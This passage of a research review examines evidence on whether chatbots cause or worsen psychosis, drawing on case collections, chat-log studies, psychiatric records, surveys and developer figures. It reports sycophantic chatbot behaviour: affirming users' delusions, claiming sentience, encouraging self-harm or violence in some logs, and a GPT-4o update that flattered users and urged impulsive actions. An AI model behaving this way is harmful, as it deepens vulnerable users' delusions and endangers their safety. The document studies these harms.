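The diagnosis makes it more plausible that she would have become manic at some point anyway, but it does not indicate when. Without the chatbot's replies, the illness and the caffeine might have brought on the same episode in the same week, or she might have stayed well until she was 14, or 25. The replies could therefore have made no difference, or they could have brought on her mania one year or twelve years early. Her messages and medical notes would look the same in each case.

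Reviewers can partly fill this gap for drugs with research on other patients. Hariri cites studies in which roughly 4% to 9% of patients on treatments that included cycloserine had psychiatric side effects. Reviewers of chatbot case reports have no comparable figure for how often affirming replies lead to psychosis.

### Reports from 185 users and relatives

Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), in *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, analysed reports from an online form run by the Human Line Project, a support group for people who believe chatbots have harmed them or someone close to them. After removing duplicates and reports with too little detail, they had 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners and friends, all submitted between August 2025 and February 2026.

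Raters with clinical experience found delusions in 102 of the 185 reports (55%). In 50 of those 102, the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs. Of all 185 reports, 57% described isolation, 21% hospital admission and 17% job loss. Four described a death by suicide. Many accounts were too brief to show how firmly the person held a belief, and the raters agreed only moderately on which ones described delusions (a kappa of 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

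According to the paper, 32% of the people had a previous psychiatric diagnosis. This figure is almost certainly too low, because the form for relatives and friends had no question about diagnoses. Of the 95 first-hand accounts, 52 (55%) mentioned a diagnosis, but only eight (8%) mentioned a psychotic disorder.

The same gap makes it harder to tell whether the chatbots started illnesses or worsened them. Raters suspected a new mental illness in 83 reports and a worsening of an old one in only 21, the reverse of the Vanderbilt result. These counts are weak evidence that catalysts are far more common than amplifiers, because the raters' agreement on what counted as a new illness was poor (a kappa of 0.35). They also suspected a new illness in 59% of the second-hand accounts but only 32% of the first-hand ones, and an illness can easily look new when nobody has asked about earlier ones.

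How people entered the sample matters even more. To fill in the form, they had to know about the group and already believe that a chatbot had done harm. People who had similar conversations but blamed bipolar disorder would probably not have written in, nor would people who still believed their delusions. Anyone whose chatbot had talked them out of a delusion would have had no harm to report, so it is unsurprising that only three reports described a chatbot challenging the person's beliefs.

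A psychiatric diagnosis could also make people more or less likely to report harm, for instance by leading them to blame the illness. The 55% figure therefore doesn't measure how much susceptibility raises the risk.

Most of the 86 reports that dated the start of the harm placed it between April and September 2025. In April 2025, OpenAI acknowledged that an update had made GPT-4o too sycophantic, and ChatGPT began to remember details across conversations. Either change could have increased the harm, but Morrin and colleagues point out that more people were also using chatbots. The form opened that August, which could also have produced a peak because harms from the spring and summer were recent.

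### Chat logs from 19 users

Chat logs don't depend on users' memories of their conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is based on 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm or whose families reported it. One user had died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. GPT-4o accounted for 81% of the conversations.

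The researchers drew up 28 codes by reading samples of the logs. Some codes describe the user's messages, such as those expressing suicidal thoughts, and others describe the chatbot's, such as those claiming sentience. A language model then scored every message against the codes. In a check of 560 decisions, the model matched the majority of human raters 78% of the time, though it did much worse on some codes.

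The paper says in one place that over 70% of chatbot messages showed sycophancy, and in another that over 80% did. Both figures need careful reading, because the category includes the 36% of messages that restated what the user had said to show understanding, which therapists also do. The 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are more worrying. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21% of its messages, and did so at least once in all but one of the logs.

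Two researchers read every message that the model had flagged as suicidal or violent and confirmed 69 suicidal and 82 violent ones, but the model may have missed others. The chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help after 56% of the suicidal messages, but encouraged or facilitated self-harm after about 10%. It discouraged violence after only 17% of the violent messages and encouraged it after a third of them, although one passage of the paper gives the rate of encouragement as 17%.

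These figures show that the chatbot often behaved badly with these users, but not that it treated them differently from anyone else. The researchers had no logs from unharmed users and excluded logs without signs of delusion. Sycophancy might be almost as common in harmless conversations. It could still be a component cause of the harm, just as yellow corn is a cause of yellow legs in a flock where every bird eats it. To learn what distinguishes the users who came to harm, researchers would have to code ordinary users' logs in the same way and find out who was susceptible. Moore and colleagues had no medical diagnoses to help them identify susceptible users.

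After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to present itself as sentient. Users' own messages may therefore influence how much risky behaviour they receive. Conversations also went on more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side. Romantic replies may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more inclined to romance.

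### Why cases cannot show how common the harm is

To estimate how common the harm is, researchers need to know how many users were at risk and what share of those harmed came forward. Collections of cases provide neither number, even when combined. Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as an analysis of 35 reported instances, but these are publications of very different kinds, including opinion articles, a survey of 1,004 students and the entire chat-log study. The same person could also appear in more than one collection, because the Human Line Project supplied both the 185 reports and some of the chat logs.

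Many people would also fall ill while using a chatbot that did them no harm. In the invented example, a million users have 298 episodes a year even when every reply is careful. Morrin and colleagues put the number of people who use ChatGPT each week at 900 million. At the invented rate, they would have about 268,000 episodes a year without any contribution from affirming replies, which is more than all the published collections of cases contain. If affirming replies doubled the risk, there would be about 268,000 more, and the individual stories might look much the same.

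## Clinical records, surveys and population rates

Health service records show how many patients were treated, which provides a denominator that collections of cases lack. Olsen, Reinecke-Tellefsen and Østergaard (2026), in *Potentially harmful consequences of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot use among patients*, searched psychiatric service records from the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million residents.

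### Psychiatric records in Denmark and Tennessee

The search covered nearly 54,000 patients treated between September 2022 and June 2025, and more than ten million notes. According to Petrova (2026), in *AI and mental health*, the researchers looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and twenty misspellings that ChatGPT suggested. They found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled disagreements by discussion.

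They judged that chatbot use had potentially harmful consequences for 38 patients. Delusions got worse in 11 of them. In six, the chatbot seemed to worsen suicidal thoughts, or the patient asked it about ways to self-harm. Five used it to fixate on calories, which worsened their eating disorders. Mania got worse in a few, and others used chatbots compulsively to relieve obsessive thoughts. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed constructive, such as learning about their symptoms or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks.

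The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the 54,000, but this is not the rate at which chatbots harmed psychiatric patients. The researchers acknowledge that some of the 38 might have got worse at the same time without a chatbot. The 54,000 also include an unknown number of people who never used one, so the risk among users could be much higher. Not all of the harms involve affirming replies, since a patient who counts calories with a chatbot could have used an app instead.

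The figure of 38 is not an upper limit either. Staff did not routinely ask about chatbots, so they appear in the notes only when they happened to come up. The search terms would miss a note that named only another company's product, and people who never reached psychiatric care had no notes to search. Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that the study shows only "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many similar cases went unrecorded, but the metaphor implies that chatbots harmed the 38, which nobody has established. The true number of patients harmed could be far above 38 or somewhat below it.

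Potentially harmful entries became more common over time. Østergaard attributes part of the increase to greater staff awareness, and more patients were presumably using chatbots too. The counts of 38 harmful and 32 constructive uses are no more informative, because staff have more reason to record a conversation that went wrong than one that helped.

The Vanderbilt study was larger. Bergson and colleagues examined the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care between December 2022 and April 2026, and linked psychosis to chatbot use in 28 of them, or 0.013%. They also describe this percentage as conditional on a diagnosis of psychosis, but the 215,712 seem to include patients without that diagnosis, so the share among patients with psychosis would be higher. In Denmark, the 11 patients whose delusions worsened were 0.02% of the total. The two figures are close, but both depend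 on what staff happened to write down.

Two other findings from Vanderbilt are suggestive. First episodes of psychosis were far more common among the 28 patients (61%) than among 17 others whose chatbot use was neutral, such as looking up recipes (18%). Bergson and colleagues infer that people may be especially vulnerable early in the illness. The difference may also arise because clinicians ask more questions when somebody first becomes psychotic, and so learn more about their chatbot use. Staff recorded 24 of the 28 cases after OpenAI released GPT-4o, a model known for sycophancy, in May 2024. But more than half of the study period came after the release, and chatbot use was growing, so most cases would probably have occurred in that period whatever the model was like.

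### A survey of young adults at risk

To learn whether susceptible people use chatbots differently, researchers also have to survey people who are not patients. For *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 25 in July 2025 through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. After exclusions, 952 participants remained, of whom 846 had used generative AI.

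Participants filled in a 21-item questionnaire about experiences that can precede psychosis and how distressing they were. A distress score of 20 or more counted as elevated risk, which put 241 of the AI users in the elevated-risk group and 605 in the low-risk group. People with high scores are more likely to be found at risk if a clinician assesses them, but they are not necessarily about to become psychotic.

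People at elevated risk were no more likely to have tried generative AI, but they used it more often and more personally:

| | Low risk | Elevated risk | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses chatbots several times a day | 10% | 22% | 2.56 (1.71–3.83) |
| Six or more conversations on a day of use | 9% | 18% | 2.10 (1.36–3.25) |
| Typical session over 30 minutes | 10% | 13% | 1.32 (0.84–2.08) |
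| Sees AI as a therapist | 22% | 46% | 3.08 (2.24–4.24) |
| Sees AI as a friend | 29% | 51% | 2.52 (1.85–3.43) |
| "AI has shown me how others are trying to control my actions" | 6% | 25% | 5.20 (3.35–8.09) |
| "AI provides me facts about how others are working to harm me" | 3% | 17% | 6.32 (3.59–11.15) |

The last two rows come from a new 16-item scale of delusion-like experiences with AI. Between 13% and 31% of the elevated-risk group agreed with each item, and scores on the scale correlated at 0.40 with scores on the risk questionnaire.

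Part of that correlation may come from the questions. Both questionnaires ask about suspicious or grandiose ideas, so a generally suspicious person will tend to score highly on both. Buck and Maheux partly concede this when they mention possible overlap between the measures. Some items are also ordinary political opinions, such as the view that AI companies use personal data to influence world events, which many people with no sign of psychosis hold.

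The survey doesn't include the chatbots' replies, so it can't show whether someone who agreed that AI had provided "facts" about a plot received an affirming reply or read a plot into a sensible one. But the results make it likely that susceptible users raise delusional ideas with chatbots more often than other users do.

### Inflated estimates of a real harm

Suppose that in the invented example, 60% of susceptible users and 20% of the others receive affirming replies. As before, these replies double each recipient's risk.

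| Invented figures | Affirming replies | Careful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Susceptible users | 12,000 | 8,000 |
| Cases among them | 240 | 80 |
| Other users | 196,000 | 784,000 |
| Cases among them | 39 | 78 |
| Cases per 100,000 users, both groups together | 134 | 20 |

A researcher who knew nothing about susceptibility would divide 134 by 20 and report a relative risk of 6.7. The true relative risk is 2, and the difference is due to confounding by susceptibility.

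The same researcher would also overestimate how many cases the affirming replies caused. At the rate for careful replies, the 208,000 users who received affirming ones would have had about 42 cases. They had 279, so the researcher would attribute about 238 to the affirming replies, which actually caused about 140. A developer could fairly object that the estimate was 70% too high, but that would still leave about 140 people harmed. Susceptible users are 6% of those who received affirming replies and account for 120 of the 140 extra cases.

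Analysing the two groups separately would recover the true relative risk here, because the example has only two levels of susceptibility. Susceptibility varies more among real users. Among users with bipolar disorder, for example, the least stable may also talk to chatbots the most, so adjusting for the diagnosis alone would remove only some of the confounding.

Reverse causation is a separate problem. Some patients use chatbots heavily, but their doctors don't know whether the use or the illness came first. Karthik Sarma, the San Francisco psychiatry resident, calls the relationship between chatbots and psychosis a "chicken and egg" problem in UCSF's *Psychiatrists hope chat logs can reveal the secrets of AI psychosis*.

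Suppose that, in the invented example, half of the 158 people who fell ill after careful replies then began telling the chatbot about their delusions, and it began to affirm them. Those affirming replies came too late to cause the episodes. But if researchers surveyed users at the end of the year and asked only whether they had *ever* received affirming replies, these 79 cases would count as exposed, and the crude relative risk would rise from 6.7 to about 17. Separating susceptible users from the others would no longer give the right answer either, because the relative risk would be about 4.6 for susceptible users and 8 for the rest. To correct this error, researchers need to know when each episode began and when the affirming replies began.

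Buck and Maheux asked all their questions at once, so they could not tell whether psychosis risk or AI use came first. They say psychosis risk may affect AI use, AI use may affect psychosis risk, a third factor may affect both, or several of these may be true.

### The wave that never came

In *Rethinking AI Psychosis*, Nielsen and Osler (2026) suggest that if chatbots could cause psychosis from scratch, "we might expect to see significantly higher rates of clinical incidents", because so many people now use them. They think it more plausible that chatbots aggravate existing problems, and that vulnerable people may seek out more intense conversations. They cite no figures on how rates have changed. Torous, a clinician, similarly reports that he never saw the expected wave of patients. He told the Harvard Gazette that people are not coming to hospital saying "AI caused this", but someone who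 still believes a delusion is unlikely to say that.

The argument is good at ruling out large effects. If everyone in a country used the invented chatbot and all its replies changed from careful to affirming, cases would double and psychiatric services would notice. Smaller effects are much harder to detect.

Even if nothing changes, the number of new cases varies from year to year by chance. If a country expects *N* cases a year, a comparison of one year with the next has an 80% chance of detecting a rise (at the usual 5% significance level) only if the rise is at least about 2.8 × √(2*N*). With the invented rate of 298 new cases per million people, that gives:

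| Population | Expected new cases a year | Smallest rise a register would probably detect |
|---|---|---|
| 1.4 million (the Central Denmark Region) | 417 | 81 cases (19%) |
| 6 million (roughly Denmark) | 1,788 | 167 cases (9%) |
| 60 million | 17,880 | 530 cases (3%) |

Suppose that one person in ten uses the chatbot, and that affirming replies reach 60% of susceptible users and 20% of the others. In the country of 6 million, the replies would cause about 84 extra cases a year, a rise of just under 5%. Researchers using the national register would probably not detect the rise, and a psychiatrist would probably not notice seeing 105 new patients instead of 100.

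Rates can change for reasons other than chatbots and chance. If they didn't, a country of 60 million could detect a rise of 5%. OrthoAtlanta's *Millennials, Gen Z Suffering Increased Rates Of Psychosis, Schizophrenia* describes a study of more than 12 million people born in Ontario between 1960 and 2009, over 152,000 of whom had been diagnosed with a psychotic disorder. Rates have risen among people born from the 1980s onwards, many of whom reached adulthood long before ChatGPT existed. The lead researcher, Daniel Myran, says nobody yet knows why. Against a rising trend, a small effect of chatbots would be hard to see, and it would be easy to blame chatbots for a rise that had other causes.

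Emergency department data have the same problem. Mental health visits in the United States rose from 5,129 per 100,000 emergency visits in January 2026 to 5,328 later in the year, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *Mental health ED visits on the rise in 2026* (2026). This 4% rise is nearly as large as the one in the invented example, and it could reflect the season or a fall in other kinds of visit. Visits for suspected suicide attempts among adolescents increased during 2020 and 2021 and decreased in 2022, all before chatbots were widely used, according to *Emergency Department Visits for Suspected Suicide Attempts*. The same source puts US deaths by suicide in 2024 at about 49,000. By the formula above, national figures could reliably show an increase only if there were nearly 900 additional deaths in a year, even if no other trend affected them.

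### Harms that new-case rates leave out

The calculation so far assumes that every extra case is a first diagnosis. A register of first diagnoses would not count relapses, and most of the extra cases in the example are among susceptible users. If all of those users were already on the register, it would record only about 12 of the 84 extra cases.

Accelerated cases, which would have happened later anyway, barely affect the rate either. Suppose that every year affirming replies bring forward one in ten of the country's first episodes by six months. In the first year, the register records the usual cases plus those brought forward from the first half of the second year, a rise of 5%. The second year loses those cases but gains the same number from the third, so the rate returns to normal and stays there, even though about 179 people a year still fall ill six months early. If people took up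 the chatbot gradually, the initial rise would be smaller and spread over several years.

Worsening an existing illness adds no new cases. A man whose delusion lasts five months instead of one still counts as one case, and so does a man who refuses treatment because a chatbot advised him to. To look for this kind of harm, researchers would have to examine readmissions, compulsory admissions, the length of hospital stays and the time between first symptoms and treatment.

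Some new cases may never reach a register. Nielsen and Osler hypothesize that many of the people in press reports may have had acute and transient psychotic disorder, in which delusions come on suddenly and clear within weeks or even days. If they are right, some people may recover before a psychiatrist sees them.

The absence of a wave of psychosis cases is therefore decent evidence that chatbots do not often cause psychosis in people who would otherwise have stayed well. It does not show that they never do, because the other component causes may be rare. And it is only very weak evidence against exacerbation, which Nielsen and Osler consider more likely. They object that "AI-induced psychosis" makes no more sense as a diagnosis than "job loss psychosis" would, which is a good reason to avoid the label. But losing a job can still contribute to a breakdown, and the lack of such a diagnosis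 would not excuse an employer who dismissed someone unfairly.

### Comparing people with themselves

Researchers can use a register to compare a population with itself at different times. They can also do this with individuals, by checking whether a person's episodes begin more often in periods when a chatbot is affirming delusional ideas than in other periods. Epidemiologists call this design a self-controlled case series and often use it to study the side effects of vaccines. A person's genes, childhood and long-standing diagnoses are the same in both periods, so they cannot confound the comparison. In the invented example, this design would give a relative risk of 2 instead of 6.7.

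The design needs only people who have had an episode, and not very many of them. Suppose users receive affirming replies in half of the weeks studied. If the replies double the risk, two-thirds of episodes will begin in those weeks, compared with half if the replies have no effect. About 70 episodes would give researchers an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If affirming replies occurred in only one week in ten, researchers would need about 125 episodes. A few large hospitals could probably find that many patients, but researchers would also need unusually detailed information about each one.

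Researchers would need dated chat logs, with each reply coded as affirming or not. UCSF says its study with Stanford University aims to compare patients' chat logs with their treatment records. The study could provide some of this data. Researchers would also need the date when symptoms began, which may be weeks before admission.

Researchers would also have to decide how long after an affirming reply to keep looking for an episode. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination* (2026) reports that a minority of users seem to drift towards delusions or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, and that risk rarely appears at a single tipping point. Checking only the following day would miss most of such an effect, while checking the following three months would catch it but leave more time for something else to go wrong in the user's life.

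Comparing people with themselves does not rule out causes that change from week to week. Ms. A, for example, had lost sleep before both of her psychotic episodes. A study would therefore need a record of each person's sleep, drug use and changes in medication. Hospital treatment for an episode can also end chatbot use, as it did for the patient whose care plan included "no ChatGPT". This violates the standard method's assumption that an episode does not affect later exposure. Researchers can avoid that assumption by using a variant called the case-crossover design, which compares the last weeks before each episode with earlier weeks.

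Reverse causation is harder to deal with. In the weeks before a recognisable episode, a person may already be telling the chatbot about odd ideas, so affirming replies would become more frequent even if they did no harm. The best way to guard against this is to study changes that users did not cause. When a developer updates a model, the replies change for huge numbers of people at once, whatever their mental state. If the same group of users had more episodes after a more sycophantic version came out, and fewer after the developer withdrew it, their illness could not explain the timing. The GPT-4o update of April 2025 is an obvious candidate for such a study, although OpenAI withdrew it within days, which left little time for episodes to develop.

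Even a very good study of this kind could not separate episodes that would not otherwise have happened from those that only happened sooner. To do that, researchers would also have to follow similar users who received careful replies, and follow them long enough to see how many fell ill later.

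## What companies' usage figures count

Chatbot developers already hold the dated conversations that such a study would need, and two of them have published figures from their own records. The best-known figures come from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that about 0.07% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Irina Raicu of the Markkula Center for Applied Ethics noted that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so the estimate amounts to about 560,000 people.

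| Possible signs in users' messages | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

The same person can appear in more than one row. In the suicide row, the share of users covers only explicit signs, while the share of messages also covers implicit ones.

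These are counts of people whose messages showed signs of distress. Someone who tells ChatGPT about a suicide plan counts once, whether the chatbot refers them to a crisis line or encourages them. ChatGPT may have harmed some of the 560,000, but the count doesn't show how many. It is also a weekly count, so the total over a year could be anywhere from 560,000, if the same users showed signs every week, to about 29 million, if different users did each week.

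### How OpenAI made its estimates

OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, that describe sensitive conversations and how the model should respond to them. Outside clinicians reviewed the definitions, and an automated system flagged conversations that seemed to match. OpenAI says that because the signs are so rare, the system can't catch a useful share of real cases without also raising some false alarms.

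The false alarms could outnumber the real cases. Suppose, hypothetically, that 240,000 of the 800 million users really showed signs of psychosis or mania, and that the system caught 80% of them, or 192,000. If it also wrongly flagged one in every 2,170 of the other users, that would add about 368,000 people. Only about a third of the 560,000 flagged users would then have shown real signs. OpenAI did not give its false-alarm rate with the estimate. The true number could also be higher than 560,000, because some people with delusions never mention them to a chatbot.

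Psychiatrists and psychologists also reviewed more than 1,800 of the chatbot's replies in serious mental health situations, comparing the latest version of GPT-5 with earlier models. GPT-5 gave 39% fewer undesirable replies than GPT-4o in conversations about psychosis, mania and similar problems, and 52% fewer in conversations about self-harm and suicide. The experts agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Their ratings do not confirm the 0.07% figure because they did not diagnose users.

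OpenAI also estimated that undesirable replies in difficult everyday mental health conversations had fallen by 65% since the August version of GPT-5. This figure is closer to the exposure that matters, because it concerns the chatbot's behaviour. But a percentage fall doesn't show how common undesirable replies still are unless the starting rate is known. A 65% fall would leave 7% of replies undesirable if the starting rate was 20%, but only 0.7% if it was 2%.

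OpenAI's test scores are harder still to turn into numbers of people, because the tests use deliberately difficult conversations. On one test, the share of acceptable replies about mental health rose from 27% to 92% between the August and October versions of the model. The tests also change. In October, OpenAI scored the August version at 51% for emotional reliance. A month later, what appears to be the same version scored 69% in OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). In that document, GPT-5.1 Instant did slightly worse than its predecessor on the mental health test (88% against 94%) but slightly better in early measurements among real users. The improvement among real users was statistically weak.

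Later documents have not made the 0.07% much easier to interpret. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reported a higher number of weekly users, more than 900 million, but gave no new estimate of how many showed signs of illness. Multiplying the old rate by the new number gives 630,000 people, but this estimate assumes that neither the users nor the chatbot had changed. In August 2026 OpenAI was still publishing scores from deliberately unrepresentative tests, and said it monitored real use after each launch.

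### Why background rates do not settle the matter

The 0.07% is not directly comparable with the Ontario study's figure for psychotic disorders, in which a little over 1% of people had received a diagnosis at some time. OpenAI counted only people whose messages showed signs of psychosis or mania in one particular week. The Ontario figure includes people whose last episode was decades ago and leaves out people who have had mania without psychosis. The gap between the two figures therefore doesn't show that ChatGPT's users are unusually healthy. For a fair comparison, researchers would need to know how many similar people would show such signs in an average week if the chatbot behaved differently, and they can't learn that from a register of diagnoses.

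They would also need to know it quite precisely. Suppose that in the invented example of a million users, each episode is visible in a user's messages for ten weeks. In an average week, about 57 users would show signs if all replies were careful, and about 115 if all were affirming. An outsider who saw only the 115 could not tell whether the chatbot was harmful or was harmless but had users twice as prone to illness. The weekly figure would also double if affirming replies caused no new episodes but made each one last twice as long.

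A low rate therefore doesn't show that a chatbot is harmless, and a high one doesn't show that it does harm.

### Claude's replies in 1.5 million conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) concentrated on what Anthropic's chatbot Claude did. It analysed 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025, looking for any that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions. One language model screened out conversations where this was hardly possible, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a lenient standard on a four-level scale because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement.

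The model rated 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, as having severe potential for "reality distortion", meaning that Claude confirmed delusional beliefs or supplied fabricated information. In some of these, users described surveillance and persecution, and Claude replied with words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". Anthropic reports severe potential for distorting values in about 1 in 2,100 conversations and for distorting actions in about 1 in 6,000.

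The 0.076% figure resembles OpenAI's 0.07% only by coincidence. OpenAI counted weekly users according to what they wrote, while Sharma and colleagues counted conversations, largely according to what Claude wrote. Their figure is closer to the exposure a developer controls, but it is not a count of affirmed delusions. In the conversations rated moderate or severe for reality distortion, the most common subject was what somebody else was thinking or feeling. Claude mostly agreed too readily with what users already believed, and it rarely invented anything outright.

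In 0.048% of conversations, users showed signs of having adopted a false belief or acted on one, such as writing "you've opened my eyes". Sharma and colleagues consider their estimates of such effects a lower bound, because people may act later without telling Claude. But 0.048% could also be too high as a measure of harm that Claude caused, since a person who thanks a chatbot for confirming a conspiracy may have been just as convinced beforehand.

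About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe user vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. The more vulnerable users seemed, the more often their conversations had moderate or severe potential for distortion, and the more often they showed signs that distortion had occurred. The pattern was similar for users who were emotionally attached to Claude, depended on it or treated it as an authority. Being attached to Claude and treating it as an authority were most strongly linked to signs of actual distortion.

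This result fits the idea that susceptible users receive more affirming replies, but the same language model rated both the user's vulnerability and Claude's replies from the same transcript. A user who describes being followed by intelligence agencies may seem vulnerable because of the same belief Claude is affirming. A user with bipolar disorder who writes calmly may not seem vulnerable.

In a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion received an above-average share of thumbs-up ratings. The share fell below average when users seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret, but stayed above average when they seemed to have adopted false beliefs. User satisfaction is therefore poor evidence that a conversation did no harm, and a developer that trains a chatbot to earn good ratings may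 be rewarding it for affirming delusions. That risk depends on what else the training rewards. When Sharma and colleagues tested one of the scoring models that developers use in training, it neither strongly favoured nor strongly penalised such replies.

### The sycophantic update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o whose training gave new weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and several other changes together weakened the part of the training that had kept sycophancy in check. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

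OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Late on Sunday it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the sycophancy. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Before the release, OpenAI ran an A/B test, in which some users received the new version while others kept the old one. The test recorded their ratings, preferences and patterns of use, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests that OpenAI required before a launch measured sycophancy. After the release, OpenAI monitored early use and feedback. Its published explanation contains no data on users' health.

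An event like this is a natural experiment because it changes people's exposure for reasons unrelated to their health. Whether anyone could have detected extra episodes in only four days depends on the data they had.

A rise would be easiest to detect if the update had immediately moved every user from the invented risk with careful replies to the invented risk with affirming ones. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* put the number of active users at 500 million. Over four days, those users would have had about 1,600 episodes without the update and about 1,600 more because of it. OpenAI could easily have detected such a rise if it had known which users fell ill. But a country of 60 million people, one in ten of whom used ChatGPT, would have had only about 20 episodes more than the usual 196. Researchers with a national register would probably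 have missed any rise smaller than about 55.

### The retirement of GPT-4o

Later model changes lasted longer. In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, but soon restored GPT-4o for paying users after many complained. OpenAI (2026) then announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, by which time only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

After August 2025, GPT-4o's users were people who paid for it and preferred it, so their mental health may have differed from that of other users. By February 2026, only its most loyal users were left. A study of what happened to them might reveal a lot about people deeply attached to a chatbot, but not much about everyone else.

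Removing a model can also cause distress. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes a Japanese user who had lost "a friend of my heart" and "cried all morning". *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed posts in which people wrote as if somebody had taken away a trusted colleague. A short study could therefore make a safer model look more dangerous, because any increase in mental health crises in the week after the switch to GPT-5 might have come from the loss of GPT-4o rather than from anything GPT-5 said.

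*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compared how GPT-4o and two newer models replied to identical scripted messages. The messages covered 14 situations, including grief, panic attacks and suicidal thoughts. Another language model scored the 2,100 replies from 1 to 10. GPT-5-mini scored higher than GPT-4o for recognising a crisis (9.2 versus 8.4) but lower for avoiding unsafe advice (9.3 versus 9.7). Empathy scores hardly differed, although users had complained that the newer models were cold.

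In a conversation about self-harm by a minor, GPT-4o scored only 3.6 for recognising the crisis in early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. So the change of model may have mattered to some suicidal users. But none of the 14 situations involved delusions, and no real user's health was at risk.

Sharma and colleagues studied real conversations over a longer period. Among those that users had rated, the share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose between late 2024 and late 2025. It rose sharply around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. Sharma and colleagues do not attribute the increase to any single cause. The new models alone may not explain it, because the rise continued over several months instead of happening all at once, and signs of vulnerability among users rose too. The mix of rated conversations may also have changed.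 If better models made fewer simple mistakes, fewer people would have complained about those, and emotional conversations would have made up more of the sample.

### From a change of model to a number of cases

To estimate how many episodes a new version caused, researchers could compare the change in the number of episodes among users who received it with the change over the same period among similar users who did not. Economists call this method difference-in-differences, and it removes the effect of anything that changes the risk equally in both groups.

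Suppose two groups of a million users have 298 episodes each (an invented figure) in a year when the chatbot gives careful replies. The next year, a recession raises everyone's risk by 10%, and one group switches to a version that gives affirming replies.

| Invented figures | First year | Second year | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that receives affirming replies | 298 | 656 | 358 |
| Group that keeps careful replies | 298 | 328 | 30 |

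The two increases differ by 328, the net number of extra cases that affirming replies caused in the second year. Someone who simply compared the counts before and after would have attributed all 358 to the chatbot.

The method works only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend. Users of a rival chatbot may make a poor comparison group, because different products attract different people. A gradual release is better, especially if the developer randomly chooses who gets the new version first.

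OpenAI's A/B tests already come close to this. Before launching GPT-5.1, OpenAI used them to compare how often different versions gave undesirable replies to distressed users, but the tests were small and the replies rare, so the estimates were imprecise. Episodes of illness would probably be rarer still. With the invented risks, a four-week test would need about a million users in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. A developer could not ethically give a million people a version it believed to be harmful, but it could follow what happens to users when it introduces a version it believes to be safe.

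Outside researchers can do some of this work. In 2026 Anthropic let three groups analyse about 250,000 conversations each without seeing individual users' data. One of them, the AI evaluation organisation METR, studied coding sessions from before and after the release of a new Claude model to compare usage. The same design could track how often a model's replies affirm delusional ideas.

Even so, the researchers would need to know what happened to users outside the chat. A user who goes into hospital or dies stops writing, and in usage data looks the same as one who has lost interest. To tell them apart, researchers would have to follow the same users for months and ask their permission to link their conversations to medical records. OpenAI's published estimate covers a single week, and Sharma and colleagues examined each conversation separately, so neither can show whether a user was ill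 three months after a chatbot confirmed their suspicions.

Researchers would also need separate results for susceptible users. In the earlier invented example, affirming replies reached 60% of susceptible users and 20% of the others, and caused about 140 extra cases a year. Suppose the developer then adds a safeguard that works well in short, ordinary conversations but badly in long, strange ones. Affirming replies now reach 10% of the other users but 80% of susceptible ones. The number of people who receive them falls by 45%, from 208,000 to 114,000, while the number of extra cases rises from 140 to 170. If the developer published only the fall in recipients, it could truthfully report a large improvement even though its chatbot had done more harm that year.

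## Experiments with human and simulated users

In an experiment, researchers randomly assign each person a chatbot, so a user's illness can't influence which replies they receive. Several teams have run such trials, but they measured loneliness, mood and attachment, not episodes of psychosis or mania. Other teams have tested chatbots on simulated users, who can't come to harm.

### Four weeks with ChatGPT

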